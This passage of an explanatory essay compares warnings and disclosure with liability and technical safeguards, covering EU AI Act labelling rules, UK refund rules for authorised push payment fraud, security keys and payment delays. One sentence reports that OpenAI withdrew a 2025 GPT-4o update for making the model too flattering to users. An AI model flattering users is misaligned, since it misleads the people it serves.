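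Nick Chater and George Loewenstein developed a broader version of this criticism in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). I-frame policies try to help individuals make better choices, while s-frame policies change the rules and incentives everyone faces. Chater and Loewenstein argue that a focus on individuals has distracted from more effective reforms, and that companies have encouraged this focus to avoid regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. They also cite experiments in which people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could choose a mild measure aimed at individual behaviour instead.

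Phishing training fits this description if an employer keeps training staff but still relies on passwords that attackers can steal. The criticism is harder to prove for AI labels, because nobody knows whether lawmakers would have passed stricter rules without them. Individual and systemic measures can also work together, as they do when employees report phishing emails.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxed some rules on AI and tightened others. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to support the development of this knowledge. The regulation also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, and requires providers of other tools to guard against such use. A visible label would do little for the victims, since these images can humiliate someone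 even if every viewer knows they are fake.

One reply from supporters of disclosure is that people may have a right to know they are talking to a machine, even if knowing does not change what they do. A patient with an untreatable disease has a similar claim to know the diagnosis. Experiments on persuasion cannot refute this argument, because it does not depend on disclosure changing behaviour.

Disclosure also respects people's autonomy, which the European Commission gives as one of its purposes. A warning leaves people free to watch an AI-made film or pay an unusual supplier, whereas a block decides for them. But people can decide freely only if they have the information that matters. For someone who already knows that a chatbot is an AI, that information is more likely to be the chatbot's goal than its identity, so autonomy is a stronger argument for intent disclosure than for identity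 disclosure.

Labels can also help regulators even when viewers ignore them. If an advertiser must label a deepfake, a regulator can prove a breach by showing that the label was missing, without having to find someone who was fooled. The law firm Reed Smith says a missing label could also count as a misleading omission under EU consumer law. This approach works better against known companies than against anonymous fraudsters.

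According to the Commission's guidelines, a company can meet the AI Act's disclosure duties and still break other parts of the Act, including its bans. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability but thinks they cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

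Whether a warning shifts responsibility therefore depends partly on who has to pay when it fails. British payment law offers a rare chance to see what happens when the bank usually has to pay.

### How the UK divides fraud losses

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives someone into making a bank transfer. The victim approves the payment, so the bank cannot treat it like a purchase with a stolen card. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims. Seers, a Reuters journalist, reported in 2026 that no other country required these refunds.

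The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and the required refund is capped at £85,000 per claim. A customer who loses £10,000 may bear £100 of the loss, and each bank £4,950. A customer who loses £120,000 could be left with a loss of at least £35,000, unless the bank chooses to refund more. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They would not protect an accounting department at a large company, and they don't cover transfers abroad.

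Splitting the cost gives both banks a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose a security measure costs c a year and would prevent losses of L, of which a bank would otherwise have to pay the share r. The measure saves the bank money if:

r × L > c

Before the rules, the receiving bank usually paid nothing, so r was 0. In a hypothetical example, a measure that cost that bank £300,000 and prevented £1 million in losses would have saved it nothing. If the bank now pays half of those losses, the same measure saves it £500,000, a net gain of £200,000. The incentive is still incomplete, because a measure that cost £600,000 and prevented the same losses would benefit society but lose money for either bank if it acted alone.

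### What happens when customers ignore a warning

To qualify for a refund, UK customers are expected to take account of relevant warnings, report suspected scams promptly and answer the bank's questions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. They must also agree to a police report where the rules require one. But The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that a bank can refuse a refund for carelessness only if the customer has been grossly negligent. Under the regulator's guidance, warnings should be specific to the payment, so a generic notice about fraud is not enough.

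In practice, banks rarely refuse refunds for this reason. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and about 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Many more claims failed because the rules did not cover them. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. The consumer group Which? lists common exclusions, such as international transfers, card payments and disputes with legitimate businesses.

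Because of this limit on refusals, a warning usually saves a bank money only if it stops a fraudulent payment. If banks could refuse a refund whenever a customer had dismissed a warning, the cheapest way to reduce their costs would be to show one before every payment. Customers would then see far more false alarms and would bear the losses when they ignored a correct one.

### Did the rules reduce fraud?

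The rules have helped many victims get their money back. By March 2026, banks had refunded 88 percent of the money lost in cases that qualified. Frontier Economics found that the refunded share of all losses to such scams, including those the rules do not cover, rose from 54 to 65 percent. Results still ranged from 21 to 94 percent across firms, partly because firms recorded cases differently.

Frontier Economics also found that monthly losses were about 21 percent lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest previous fraud rates, which also had the most room for improvement. In surveys and interviews, firms said the duty to refund was an important reason for strengthening their security.

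This evidence is suggestive, but the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The firms with the highest rates might have improved anyway, since a more normal year often follows an unusually bad one. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, when some victims had not yet reported their losses or realised they had been deceived. Its figures therefore provide little evidence about long-running investment scams.

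Industry figures, by contrast, show that losses rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Seers, and by 22 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance, the banking association that publishes these figures, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment takes place. Some of the cases closed in 2025 were investment scams from before the new rules, but such cases can explain less of the rise the longer it continues.

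Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules do not cover. Which? points to sharp increases in scams that use international transfers or transfers between accounts at the same bank. The refunds are therefore a clearer success than the reduction in fraud.

Critics feared that customers would become careless once they could expect a refund. The regulator sees no sign of this, but its evidence is limited because it relies on how often banks reject claims for lack of care. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the policy. It could hardly have made the rest careless, so the risk may grow as more people learn about it.

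The evaluation also lets us compare disclosure with liability. A year before the refund rules began, the regulator started publishing how much fraud occurred at the largest banking groups and how well they treated victims. Banks used the data to compare themselves with competitors, but there was little evidence that it changed their security measures or refunds. It probably also had little influence on customers' choice of bank. The duty to refund victims had a much clearer effect, although the comparison is imperfect because the two policies overlapped.

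Better security and claims handling cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in fraud gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, but only if the whole reduction is real and due to the policy. Some critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the system an "expensive refund mechanism".

Banks object that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. About two thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). In the formula, r is 0 for a social network that carries a fraudulent ad, and the network may earn money from the ad. UK Finance wants stronger duties for platforms and telecoms companies. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, but experience with the banks gives little reason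 to expect publication alone to achieve much.

Public education may still have helped. UK Finance (2025) partly credits education campaigns for a fall in scams that impersonate the police, banks and others in the first half of 2025. But the refund rules were already in force, so these figures cannot separate the two effects.

### Measures that do not rely on vigilance

Some technical measures, such as phishing-resistant login, protect people even after they have believed a lie. This kind of login replaces or supplements the password with a passkey or a physical security key. The website sends the device a random challenge, and the device signs it with a secret that works only for that site's address. If someone tries to log in on an imitation site, the address does not match, so the attacker gets nothing that would work on the real site. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000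 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017.

Google's experience was not a controlled trial, and attackers can look for ways around the key, such as persuading the help desk to reset an account. The key also would not stop a properly logged-in employee from sending money to a fraudster.

Blocking a suspicious email or website also removes the need for the user to decide, but it makes false alarms more harmful. Employees can still open a legitimate email with a mistaken warning, but if the software deletes it, a customer's order might disappear without anyone noticing. Automatic blocking is therefore best when the software is almost certain, while quarantine or a second check is better for doubtful cases.

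Payment delays counter the urgency that many fraudsters create. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to talk to someone else. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or harder, but found limited evidence of serious wider harm.

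Some victims insist on paying even after the bank has explained the scam. Singapore lets the police temporarily restrict such a person's bank account. This can protect their savings, but it interferes with autonomy much more than a warning or a short delay does, because it overrides an adult's decision about their own money.

Developers can also change how a chatbot behaves. A model that does not flatter its users protects even those who would ignore a warning about flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and users benefited whether or not they had noticed the problem.

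The EU's ban on AI tools for making intimate images without consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, turns this approach into a legal duty. Even providers whose tools have other purposes must take reasonable steps to prevent such images if people could foreseeably use the tools to make them. The regulation suggests training models to refuse, filtering their output and detecting abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing AI mark.

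| Measure | Who has to act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Employer or website | Payments that a logged-in employee makes |
| Automatic blocking | Email, browser or platform company | Attacks that the detector does not recognise |
| Payment delay | Bank | Payments that do not look suspicious |
| Safer model behaviour | AI developer | Tools from developers who do not cooperate |

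In the accounting department, a security key would not have stopped the transfer, because the fraud did not require the employee to log in to a false website. A safer model would not have helped if the criminals had used another one. A rule requiring a second signature and a call to a known number for every large payment to a new recipient could have stopped it, even if the first employee believed the cloned voice. The second employee would still need to follow the procedure when someone who sounds like the chief executive asks for an exception.
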